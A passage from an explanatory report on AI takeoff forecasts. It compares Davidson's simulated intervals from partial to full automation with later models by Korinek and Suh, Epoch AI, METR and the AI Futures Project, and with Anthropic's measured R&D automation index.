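| Percentile | Whole economy, simulated (years) | AI research, simulated (years) | Whole economy, Davidson's estimate (years) | AI research, Davidson's estimate (years) |
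|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 3rd | – | – | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | – | – |

The 12.5-year figure comes from Davidson's tables, but elsewhere in the same summary he gives about 11 years. The median also differs between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years.

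AI research has the longer median interval, 4.3 years compared with 2.9, because its interval is measured from an earlier point, when AI does only 20% of research and speeds it up by less than a factor of two.

Most of the very short intervals come from simulations where the gap was small and the largest training run's share of the world's chips had plenty of room to grow. Others come from simulations where AI had already automated much of AI research when the interval began.

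The upper end of the distribution is probably too low. Davidson calculated these percentiles only from simulations that reached full automation by 2100, which excluded at least a tenth of his runs. Progress was slowest in the excluded runs, and many would presumably have had long intervals. Assuming that full automation needs less compute shortens the intervals across the whole distribution. When he repeated the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median interval fell to 1.7 years for the economy and 3.7 for AI research.

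Davidson's own estimate keeps the median at three years but widens the range, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20 years. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of an interval under a year, mainly because AI might suddenly improve. He also lengthened intervals by about 30% to allow for slow adoption in AI research and for work such as gathering data. These changes nearly cancel at the median. His estimate does not allow for governments or companies slowing down out of caution.

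### What the model leaves out

The simulation assumes that AI improves smoothly as developers add effective compute. If it improves in jumps, even a wide gap could close quickly. Davidson finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing, but gives about a 6% chance to a large jump near human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates arriving at once. The draft's reviewer saw a good chance of such jumps and expected a much shorter interval than Davidson's if they happen. The reviewer also thought Davidson's gap was too small, and so expected that the interval might be longer than his if they don't.

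Progress might also stop while researchers look for a missing idea. Critics argued in 2023 that language models could not reason about situations unlike their training data, so no amount of compute would make them reliable enough for work where mistakes are dangerous. Part of their evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program then scored about 31% and people about 84%. That evidence is now outdated, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. Davidson replied to the critics at the time that this kind of ability might come with scale, but he accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory, and that finding them could cause long delays.

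The model also omits data and the simulated environments in which AI practises tasks. Critics have suggested that good data could become scarce if AI-written text fills the web, courts restrict training on copyrighted work, publishers block access, or professional bodies refuse to let companies record their members' work. Davidson has replied that AI-generated text could be better than random web pages. He does not know which way the omission biases the interval, since a shortage of data would lengthen it and a quick way of producing data would shorten it. He suggests that a fuller model would have a combined gap, which developers could cross with more compute or better data.

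A long interval is much easier to explain by scarce data than by Davidson's model. He argues that three claims are hard to hold together: that AI short of full automation will add tens of trillions of dollars to the economy, that full automation does not need an extremely large training run, and that decades separate the two. Such valuable AI would attract huge investment, so the largest training run would soon reach the required size. But if the first 20% of tasks were easy to automate and the rest needed records that nobody has kept, disappointed investors might spend less, and the interval could last decades even if the compute requirement were modest. The simulation cannot produce this, because its investment growth rates rise at wake-up and never collapse afterwards. Davidson calls the assumptions about investment "hacky".

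An interval of under ten years for most of the economy's tasks also looks surprisingly short compared with games, where AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level at chess, draughts and Go. Davidson replies, as he does when estimating the gap, that only the range of skill among paid players matters. He adds that the game programs received less investment and were built without help from AI, but he still thinks the comparison deserves more study.

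The reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. One partial test would be to start the model in 2012 and check its predictions for the next ten years, although its inputs probably already reflect those years. The reviewer also suggested weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results change, and listing surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

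### Whether the gains from automation are too large

The smallest gain in Davidson's formula, 1/(1 − x), requires AI to do at least as much of each automated task as people would. Firms may automate a task before AI can do that much. Suppose a customer-service agent costs $40,000 a year and brings in $60,000, while software costs $5,000 and brings in $50,000. The firm's profit is $20,000 with the agent and $45,000 with the software, so it switches, even though the task now produces less.

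Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks but does only 80% as much of each as people did, and those people move to the other half. With ρ at −0.5, the formula gives total output of 1.2 times its earlier level instead of 2 times. The shortfall should shrink as developers run more copies of the AI, unless the problem is the quality of its work rather than the amount.

Critics make two other points about economic growth. First, workers who lose tasks to AI don't immediately find equally productive work, but the model moves them at once. Second, automated tasks become cheaper and make up a smaller share of the economy. The formula already includes this second effect, because a negative ρ makes the remaining human tasks increasingly important.

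Davidson has conceded that his assumptions about world output are aggressive, but doubts that this changes the interval much. His own numbers support him. If economic growth rose from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would grow four percentage points faster, which adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year. The share of output that investors put into AI matters far more, so weak early results could have a large effect if they delayed wake-up. Overestimating the gains in research would also matter more than overestimating output, because those gains directly set the speed of progress.

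Another objection is that research teams get in each other's way. The model allows for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.7, so ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast. A 2020 estimate by Tamay Besiroglu put the exponent for three subfields of machine learning between 0.02 and 0.13. Even at 0.13, ten times as many researchers would make progress only 1.35 times as fast. Rival companies and countries also duplicate each other's work, and many new investors cannot tell a good project from a bad one.

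Davidson gives reasons to expect a milder penalty. Salaries rise when spending on a field rises, so spending data make extra researchers look less useful than they are, but his inputs describe growth in the number of people. New human researchers may also be less able than those already in the field, whereas extra copies of an AI are all equally able. A laboratory could also avoid much of the duplication by running fewer copies at a higher speed. It also seems wrong to apply the same penalty to a tool that makes each existing researcher twice as fast, since nobody new has joined the field.

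War over Taiwan could also interrupt progress, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips and was about 20 months ahead of its rivals in 2023. An interruption lengthens the interval only if it happens during it. In 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of an invasion in any three-year interval is about 12%, and a delay of 20 months would add an average of two to three months. The effect on the date of the early milestone would be larger, because there are more years before it in which an invasion could happen.

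### How the inputs depend on each other

The model's look-up table can also produce odd results. The code spaces all levels of automation in proportion to the gap, so changing the difficulty of the hardest tasks also changes the difficulty of the easiest. Suppose a forecaster raises the estimate for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁹ but still expects 20% automation at 10³². The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the compute needed for 6% of tasks falls about tenfold, from 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, although the higher estimate for the hardest tasks gives no reason to expect this.

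With these inputs the model gives an interval of about 8.6 years. If the code instead keeps the requirements below 20% fixed, the interval is about 11 years. Davidson defends the original spacing by arguing that if hard tasks turn out to lie close together, easy ones probably do too. But he also expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, and his code makes the whole distance below 20% only half as large.

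Changing one input at a time can also mislead users. If AI turns out to be hard to fit into ordinary work, the gap might be larger, the remaining human tasks might hold back output more, and firms might be unwilling to pay for AI that thinks for a long time. All of these would slow the crossing. Davidson's random draws link some inputs, such as the gap and the compute needed for full automation, but a user who raises only the gap and leaves the other inputs at their best guesses will miss the combined effect.

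The model also treats the list of tasks as fixed. AI that can do every cognitive task of 2020 will not have automated the whole economy if people have since invented new work that AI does badly. Davidson suggests handling this by raising the compute needed for full automation and making the human tasks a tighter bottleneck. But the number of new tasks depends on how long the interval lasts, which the model is supposed to calculate. The workaround seems reasonable for an interval of three years but much less so for one of twenty.

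### Capability and economic effect

All of these results concern what AI could do. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses "capabilities takeoff" for the time AI's abilities take to develop and "impact takeoff" for the time AI takes to change the world. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important but harder to forecast, since regulation, caution and shortages of equipment affect it.

Measured between the same two levels of automation, the intervals differ by the change in the delay before firms put AI to use:

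interval in effect = interval in capability + delay at the end − delay at the start

If AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and firms take two years to adopt the first systems and nine to adopt the last, the interval between 20% and full automation in practice is 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 years. If firms instead take five years to adopt the first systems and four to adopt the last, the interval is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 years.

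Either interval could be longer. Regulators might relax their rules on AI only gradually, over decades, while its abilities improve quickly. But more capable AI might be easier to adopt, because it needs less supervision and less reorganisation around its weaknesses. Davidson expects the interval in effect to be longer, though superhuman AI could quickly remove whatever was delaying its use. Competition might also shorten delays in fields that governments consider strategically important.

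The simulation does not include such delays, so its forecasts of economic growth are too fast. The slides give the median time that each quantity takes to double at different points before full automation:

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
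| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

These figures don't depend on the arbitrary starting point of 20%, and they show that most of the acceleration comes late. Hardware and software improve only slightly faster five years before the end than ten years before it.

Economists could in effect measure the interval by growth in world output, without counting tasks. Davidson proposes measuring how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls a transition slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson also compares each doubling time with the next. By his calculation, no doubling of world output since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before, and he guesses that AI will bring about two that take only a third or a quarter as long.

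Growth figures can still mislead, because a country might have very capable AI for years before its economy grows faster. Adding more AI can also stop raising output much, because production needs materials and machines as well as plans. In Davidson's model, going from 100 billion to a trillion copies of human-level AI might raise world output by much less than a factor of two.

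## Later models that describe the gap differently

Davidson's simulation assigns an amount of effective compute to each level of automation, in fixed proportions to the gap. Later models also assume that more effective compute automates more tasks, but they differ in the shape of the curve, especially near full automation. In some of them, AI never becomes able to do every task.

### Whether difficulty has an upper limit

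Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. An automation index, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do and rises at a steady rate, g, much as chips have improved under Moore's law. The share of tasks that machines can do then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

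If no task is the most complex, the distribution has an endless tail:

share not yet automated = 1 ÷ I^λ

Here λ (lambda) describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get more complex. The share of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a rate of λ × g a year. Korinek and Suh set this rate at 1% in a "business-as-usual" scenario, which gives output growth of about 2% a year, similar to that of rich countries over the past century. At that pace, going from 20% to 50% automation takes 47 years and going from 50% to 99% takes another 391, but automation never reaches 100%.

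If a most complex task does exist, with complexity I_max, they use a different rule:

share automated = log I ÷ log I_max

Because log I rises by the same amount each year, automation rises by the same number of percentage points each year and reaches 100% on a definite date.

The argument for a limit is that human brains have finite computing capacity, so no task that people can do needs infinite computation. The argument for an endless tail is partly that a society might choose to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers even if machines could do their work. This kind of tail would lengthen the interval before full automation happens, but not the interval before machines are capable of it.

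Korinek and Suh assume, rather than estimate, that the bounded path takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Both scenarios start with 61% of tasks already automated, a figure they chose so that workers' share of income would match the real economy's. That figure includes every task machines have ever taken over, not just those AI can do. The 20 and 5 years therefore cover only the last 39 percentage points, and using them as the interval from 20% would understate it. At the same constant rates, going from 20% to 100% would take about 41 years in the slower scenario and 10 in the faster one.

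The paper's fourth scenario mixes the two distributions, so that machines automate many tasks quickly and the rest slowly. Suppose AI automates 95% of tasks in five years and the remaining 5% shrinks by 1% a year. Getting from 95% to 97.5% would then take 69 years. A forecaster could correctly predict a fast rise from 20% to 95% and still be wrong by centuries about the date of full automation.

Automation can have its largest economic effects before it is complete. In their model, labour stops being scarcer than capital (machines, buildings and equipment) once the automated share reaches:

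capital ÷ (capital + labour)

This happens at 50% automation if the economy has as much capital as labour, in the model's units, and at 91% if it has ten times as much capital. Past that point, more automation adds nothing to output until people build more machines. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, when many tasks still need people. An endless tail of unautomated tasks protects wages only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. With the paper's parameter values, wages eventually stop growing if the remaining share of tasks shrinks by more than 18% a year.

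They also answer the objection that people keep inventing new tasks. They divide work into tiny "atomistic" tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and argue that new jobs only recombine these. Writing prompts for AI is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. The list of tasks can then stay fixed however long the interval lasts, an assumption that is harder to defend in Davidson's model over long periods. But atomistic tasks are much smaller than those in occupational databases, so it is hard to measure what share of them AI has automated, and therefore hard to check whether an early milestone has been reached.

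The automation index also rises at the same rate regardless of what AI can do. In an extension of the model, machines do research that makes the whole economy more productive, but this research does not speed up the index. The model therefore omits the feedback that shortens Davidson's interval from about 12 years to five.

### A gap set as a fraction of the remaining distance

Epoch AI, which wrote the code for Davidson's simulation, later published *GATE* (2025), a larger economic model. In it, an imagined planner decides how much to spend on chips, research, other equipment and consumption so as to make people as well off as possible over time. The automated share of tasks stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a starting level, and then rises in a straight line:

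automated share = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude above the starting level ÷ gap)

The 10% represents what computers could already do at the start of 2025. Full automation needs 10³⁶·⁵ operations, a figure Epoch AI takes from the Bio Anchors report, which Davidson also used.

Epoch AI does not choose the gap directly. It chooses a fraction:

gap fraction = (log C₁₀₀ − log C₂₀) ÷ (log C₁₀₀ − log C₂₀₂₅)

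C₁₀₀ and C₂₀ are the effective compute needed for 100% and 20% automation, and C₂₀₂₅ is the largest training run at the start of 2025, which *GATE* puts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The fraction is therefore the share of the distance from C₂₀₂₅ to C₁₀₀ that remains when AI reaches 20% automation. That distance is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 orders of magnitude. The appendix gives the fraction as 0.52 in one place and 0.55 in another, which makes the gap 5.6 or 5.9 orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's best guess of four.

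The higher value is based partly on some studies suggesting that AI could become capable of automating a substantial amount of work within about a decade. On the trend Epoch AI cites, training computation grows by about five orders of magnitude in a decade, which would bring the largest run to roughly 10³⁰·⁵ operations. Six of the roughly 11 orders of magnitude would then remain, or about 0.55 of the distance.

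This argument seems to count only computation, although the gap is measured in effective compute, which also includes better algorithms. In *GATE*, algorithms improve by 70% a year at the start of 2025. Ten years at that rate would add 2.3 orders of magnitude, so the decade would end near 10³³ operations and leave a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. The true correction is smaller because the model slows this improvement as algorithms approach a limit, but it would still reduce the gap.

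Epoch AI calls its evidence weak and allows any fraction from 0.4 to 0.8, or about 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude. For the lower end, it assumes that two orders of magnitude could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, and that four would therefore take it all the way. That is 4/11 of the distance, which rounds up to 0.4. For the upper end, it assumes that AI needs only two more orders of magnitude before automation starts to rise, which leaves 9/11 of the distance, or about 0.8.

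The wording and the formula also start the gap at different points. Epoch AI describes the gap as starting at the easiest tasks that AI could not yet automate, which in the model means just above 10%, while the formula starts it at 20%. If the 5.6 orders of magnitude start at 10%, as in the straight-line rule, the gap from 20% to 100% is eight ninths of that, or 5.0. If they start at 20%, the gap from 10% to 100% is 6.3 orders of magnitude. The figure comparable to Davidson's is therefore 5.0 under the first reading and 5.6 under the second.

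Setting the gap as a fraction automatically links a higher compute requirement to a larger gap, a link Davidson had to add by hand. With a fraction of 0.52, a requirement of 10³³ operations gives a gap of 3.8 orders of magnitude, and a requirement of 10⁴¹ gives eight.

However, the gap also depends on the year the simulation starts. Suppose someone restarts the model when the largest training run has 100 times as much effective compute, but keeps the same fraction. The remaining distance is then 8.8 orders of magnitude and the gap is 4.6. The 20% level now requires ten times as much effective compute, although no task has become harder. Anyone who updates the model therefore has to update the fraction as well.

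Like Davidson's simulation, *GATE* lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when the AI works. By default, this lets an AI perform tasks that would otherwise need up to 2.5 orders of magnitude more training compute, but a task that would need ten times more takes 100 times as much computation to perform. Even so, AI in the model automates nothing beyond the first 10% of tasks until effective compute has grown about 500-fold from its level at the start of 2025. This delays the early milestone without changing the interval after it.

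### A curve that never reaches 100%

Other modellers doubt that AI is still on such a flat stretch, at least in AI research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that AI was already automating 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with eight parameters instead of 33.

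He makes the automated share of AI research, f, follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve is easiest to read through the odds, the automated share divided by the remaining share:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E₅₀)^v

E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half of AI research, and v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. The odds are 0.25 at 20% automation and 99 at 99% automation, which is 396 times as high. The base-10 logarithm of 396 is about 2.6, so effective compute must rise by 2.6 ÷ v orders of magnitude.

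Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The gap from 20% to 99% is therefore between 3.9 and 10.9 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 7.4. Davidson's best guess is close to the low end. Kwa notes that David Rein would start the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5, which raises the low end of the gap to 5.5.

The curve never reaches 100% automation, because infinite odds would need infinite compute. Each step from 99% to 99.9%, or from 99.9% to 99.99%, multiplies the odds by about ten, which takes another 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude of compute. Kwa justifies this shape by arguing that, once AI does most of the work, a given improvement should automate a constant fraction of what is left. He calls this a conservative assumption.

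The interval depends heavily on which percentage a forecaster counts as full automation. If automation follows a logistic curve, about 40% of the time it takes to go from 20% to 99% is spent between 90% and 99%.

The upper part of this curve behaves like Korinek and Suh's endless tail, but the unautomated share shrinks much faster. According to METR, in early 2026 algorithms were becoming about five times as efficient each year and available computation was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, once most AI research is automated, the unautomated share of it falls by between 46% and 82% a year. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the unautomated share of work across the whole economy falls by 1% a year. If the faster rate applied to the whole economy, it would far exceed the rate of automation at which wages stop growing.

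#### From the curve to 2032

If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, crossing from 20% to 99% would take between 3.5 and 9.8 years. Kwa's model lets the speed change as AI takes over research:

growth rate of software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computation and S is the efficiency of the algorithms. Dividing L by 1 − f gives the same gain as Davidson's smallest, because Kwa assumes that the tasks AI can't do always limit the pace. The exponent α (alpha) is small, from about 0.1 to 0.35, because extra researchers also need computation for experiments. At 99% automation, each remaining task has 100 times as many people working on it, but the growth rate rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 5. The exponent β (beta) accounts for each further improvement being harder to find.

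Kwa assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and that the growth of computation also slows after 2029. His median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, though the note gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down. A rough check with constant speed gives a similar date, late 2031. With the middle value of v and a start at 37.5% automation, AI has 6.3 orders of magnitude to cross, which takes 5.7 years.

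The note reports how the median date moves when one parameter changes and the others vary over their usual ranges. Only β and 1/v move the date much. A β of 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034, while 1/v has to exceed about 3.6 before the date reaches 2036. At 3.6, effective compute must grow 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. The balance between labour and computation has little effect, because AI adds labour while developers buy more chips, and growth in either drives progress.

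Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The analysis can't support a conclusion that strong, because it varies the numbers inside one formula without changing the formula. Kwa says the numbers are educated guesses from about 15 hours of work. He also thinks he can't test the model on the past, because AI automated very little of AI research before 2025.

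In comments on the note, a developer of the larger model called the near-certainty of 99% automation before 2040 implausible, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's results. The two disagreed about how much one can infer about the slope of the curve from uplift.

Kwa calculated a limit on how flat the curve can be. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI was automating 37.5% of the work, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.375) is 1.6. If the share a year earlier was at most 20% and effective compute grew about 45-fold in between, then 1/v is at most 4.3, just above the top of his range, and the gap from 20% to 99% is at most 11.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

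The developer then corrected the uplift figure to 1.8, which lowers the limit on the gap to 8.5. If the share at the start of 2025 was really 10%, the gap is 5.0. Small changes in two guesses about the recent past therefore halve the estimate. The developer thought nobody yet had good enough evidence about uplift or about whether the curve is logistic. Kwa agreed that the modellers need better data.

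### A curve that passes 100%

The AI Futures Project began by objecting to the way Davidson's simulation and GATE derive the compute requirement from comparisons with the brain. With Davidson's 2023 settings, his simulation gave 2040 for AGI. Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. The group thought that by 2025 AI's performance on actual tasks was better evidence than comparisons with the brain, and used that performance to set how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs.

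The group's measure in 2025 was the time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. The group extrapolated the time horizon to the level at which AI could replace a leading project's coding staff. The share of coding that AI automates on the way there follows a logistic curve, as in Kwa's model, but the curve levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. The model treats all coding as automated once the curve reaches 100%. The group set the ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important coding tasks that people always do better, which it finds unrealistic.

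The ceiling has a larger effect than one would expect from its size. The table gives the distance from 20% automation in orders of magnitude of effective compute. It uses GATE's 5.6 for the straight line and the middle value of Kwa's slope for both S-curves.

| Curve | To 50% | To 90% | To 99% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 10% | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 1.7 | 4.4 | 7.4 | Never |
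| S-curve with a ceiling of 105% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The curves stay within half an order of magnitude of each other up to 90%, which is less than six months at recent growth rates, and separate only in the last tenth of the tasks. Measurements of current automation can help to estimate the slope, but they can't show which curve is right, since the three are almost the same below 50%. Kwa calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary". With a ceiling of 101%, the distance from 20% to 100% would be 7.4 orders of magnitude instead of 5.5.

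The agreement up to 90% is partly luck, because it depends on the slope and because the original models apply these curves to different work. GATE's line covers the whole economy, Kwa's curve covers AI research, and the third curve covers only coding.

### The stages after coding

Reaching 100% of coding ends only the first of three stages in the AI Futures Project's model. The other stages follow the rest of AI research:

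| Stage | What improves | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Automated Coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff |
| 2 | Research taste | Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete |
| 3 | AI that improves itself | Superintelligence, followed by the limits of intelligence |

Research taste means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The split reflects the bottleneck that remains after coding is automated. Once AI makes code abundant, a laboratory still has limited computation for experiments, so further gains in coding help less and less. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The second stage goes faster if AI already has fairly good taste when it masters coding.

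The third stage includes two milestones on the way to superintelligence. At the first, AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the model's closest equivalent to Davidson's full automation, but the group says it translates AI research skill into general ability only very roughly. An interval that ends there is therefore less certain than one that ends at the Automated Coder.

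How fast the last stage goes depends mostly on whether improvements in AI's research taste speed up further improvements. The group uses b for the ratio of each doubling time of AI's research uplift to the one before it. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.7, five doublings take about 17 months, and even an endless series would take no more than 20. If b is 1.2, five doublings take about 45 months, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. The value of b depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

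In the December 2025 version, with co-author Eli Lifland's estimates, the median b was 1.2. At that value, each doubling would take longer than the last if only taste were improving, although growing computation also helps. In 38% of the simulations b was below 1, so progress sped up from taste alone. In the simulations, the chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three years.

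The group had published a faster forecast with its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. With median settings, the new model reaches a similar coding milestone in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. The group attributes about two of those years to a smaller benefit from partial automation. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas become harder to find. It also overestimated the benefit of partly capable AI, in part because of a programming error. The group attributes one more year each to including the computation that experiments need, slower growth in computation and staff, and various updated estimates.

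This correction matters for any interval that starts at partial automation. Most of Davidson's interval falls early, so a model that overstates the early help from AI will give too short an interval.

### Extrapolating uplift

The time horizon turned out to be a weak basis for forecasting. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a coding staff, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less extra compute than the last, and according to METR this choice could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

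In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project therefore gave the most weight to uplift in coding. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The time to the Automated Coder is then:

time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

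Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, uses median estimates of 2 for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the uplift at the milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. In the full model, the uplift at the milestone is 32, which adds less than four months.

The milestone at which AI can only just replace the human coders is defined by comparing a company that has only AI with one that has only people. The uplift at that point could be as high as 20 or 32 because people and AI together get far more done than either could alone. AI working alone is limited by the tasks it does worst, and people can cover those tasks.

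Today's uplift affects the date more than the interval. If it is 1.2 instead of 2, reaching 20 takes 33 months instead of 21, but the interval from a fixed early milestone depends only on the doubling time and the two endpoints. If uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), as in Kwa's calculation, 20% automation means an uplift of 1.25. Going from 1.25 to 20 takes 6.2 doublings, or about 2.6 years. This is close to Davidson's three years, but it covers only coding rather than the whole economy.

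With that formula, the gain from AI equals the odds in Kwa's curve. At 75% automation, for example, uplift is 4, so the gain is 3, and the odds are 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. The doubling time of the gain therefore fixes the slope of his curve. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a doubling time of 5 months makes 1/v about 1.5, the steepest slope Kwa allows, while the flattest corresponds to a doubling time of about 14 months. Coding may be automating faster than the rest of AI research, but using the 5-month figure for all AI research assumes the shortest gap that Kwa considers plausible.

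"Uplift" can also mean either a gain in effective labor or a gain in research speed. In the discussion of Kwa's note, the developer explained that their uplift of 1.8 meant AI was worth having 1.8 times as many engineers. Their model takes the square root of this figure to get a speed-up of about 1.3, because engineers working in parallel get in each other's way. Using one kind of figure in a formula meant for the other would give the wrong research speed.

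The full model uses uplift to set its automation curve, which depends on three things: how much AI helps today, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The modellers previously estimated this compute requirement from the time horizon. In the uplift version, they choose the curve so that today's uplift grows at the estimated rate, then read the requirement off the curve. They also made a version based on AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance. This version extrapolates revenue until it reaches a guess of what a leading company would earn when it has an Automated Coder.

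All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

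### Why very fast intervals became less likely

The earlier version of the model assumed that better algorithms improved AI as soon as researchers found them. In reality, a developer has to train an AI system with the new algorithms before it can help with research. The 2026 version simulates the leading developer's training run, so discoveries take effect only after training.

Suppose AI finds improvements in January that would double its research ability, and a training run takes three months. Research continues at the old speed until April. If each doubling needs a new run, four doublings take at least a year, even if AI finds each set of ideas in a day. In practice the limit is less strict, because developers could shorten the runs or update an existing model. Including training time in the model makes takeoff somewhat slower and, above all, makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

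The update also corrects a form of double counting. The earlier model estimated growth in effective compute by assuming that recent progress had come without help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research, this method underestimated how much effective compute each recent gain in ability had taken, and so made the path to the Automated Coder too short. A forecaster can make the same error in a simple calculation by adding a speed-up for AI's help to a measured growth rate that already includes it.

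Some omissions have the opposite effect. The model doesn't include AI that designs and manufactures chips, so computing power grows no faster during the last stages than the modellers assumed in advance. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thinks that if the model included this, the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years.

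## Measured automation in AI laboratories and in the wider economy

All of these models need a figure for how much work AI does today, and the modelers mostly had to assume one, as Kwa did with 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026. Measurements would show whether AI has passed the early milestone and how fast its share of the work is rising.

Nobody has measured the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. AI companies instead publish proxies, such as the share of research that AI leads, the share of code it writes and how much more productive their staff feel. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan,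 Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much real work AI does.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Its own models rated AI's share of the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

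| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | At least large parts of the task, under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 or above | Most of the task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, including finding the problem and deploying the solution | 0% |

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at AL4. The share of work at AL4 was under 1% in February 2026 and grew at least 26-fold over the next six months.

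Whether AI research at Anthropic has passed a 20% milestone depends on which level a forecaster uses. It had passed by August at AL3, passed between February and August at AL4, and has not passed at AL5. Davidson's "readily automate" falls between AL4 and AL5. It goes beyond AL4 because AI must be able to replace the people who do a task, rather than only lead the task while someone supervises. But AI could replace people at running tests without choosing what to test, which would not count as AL5.

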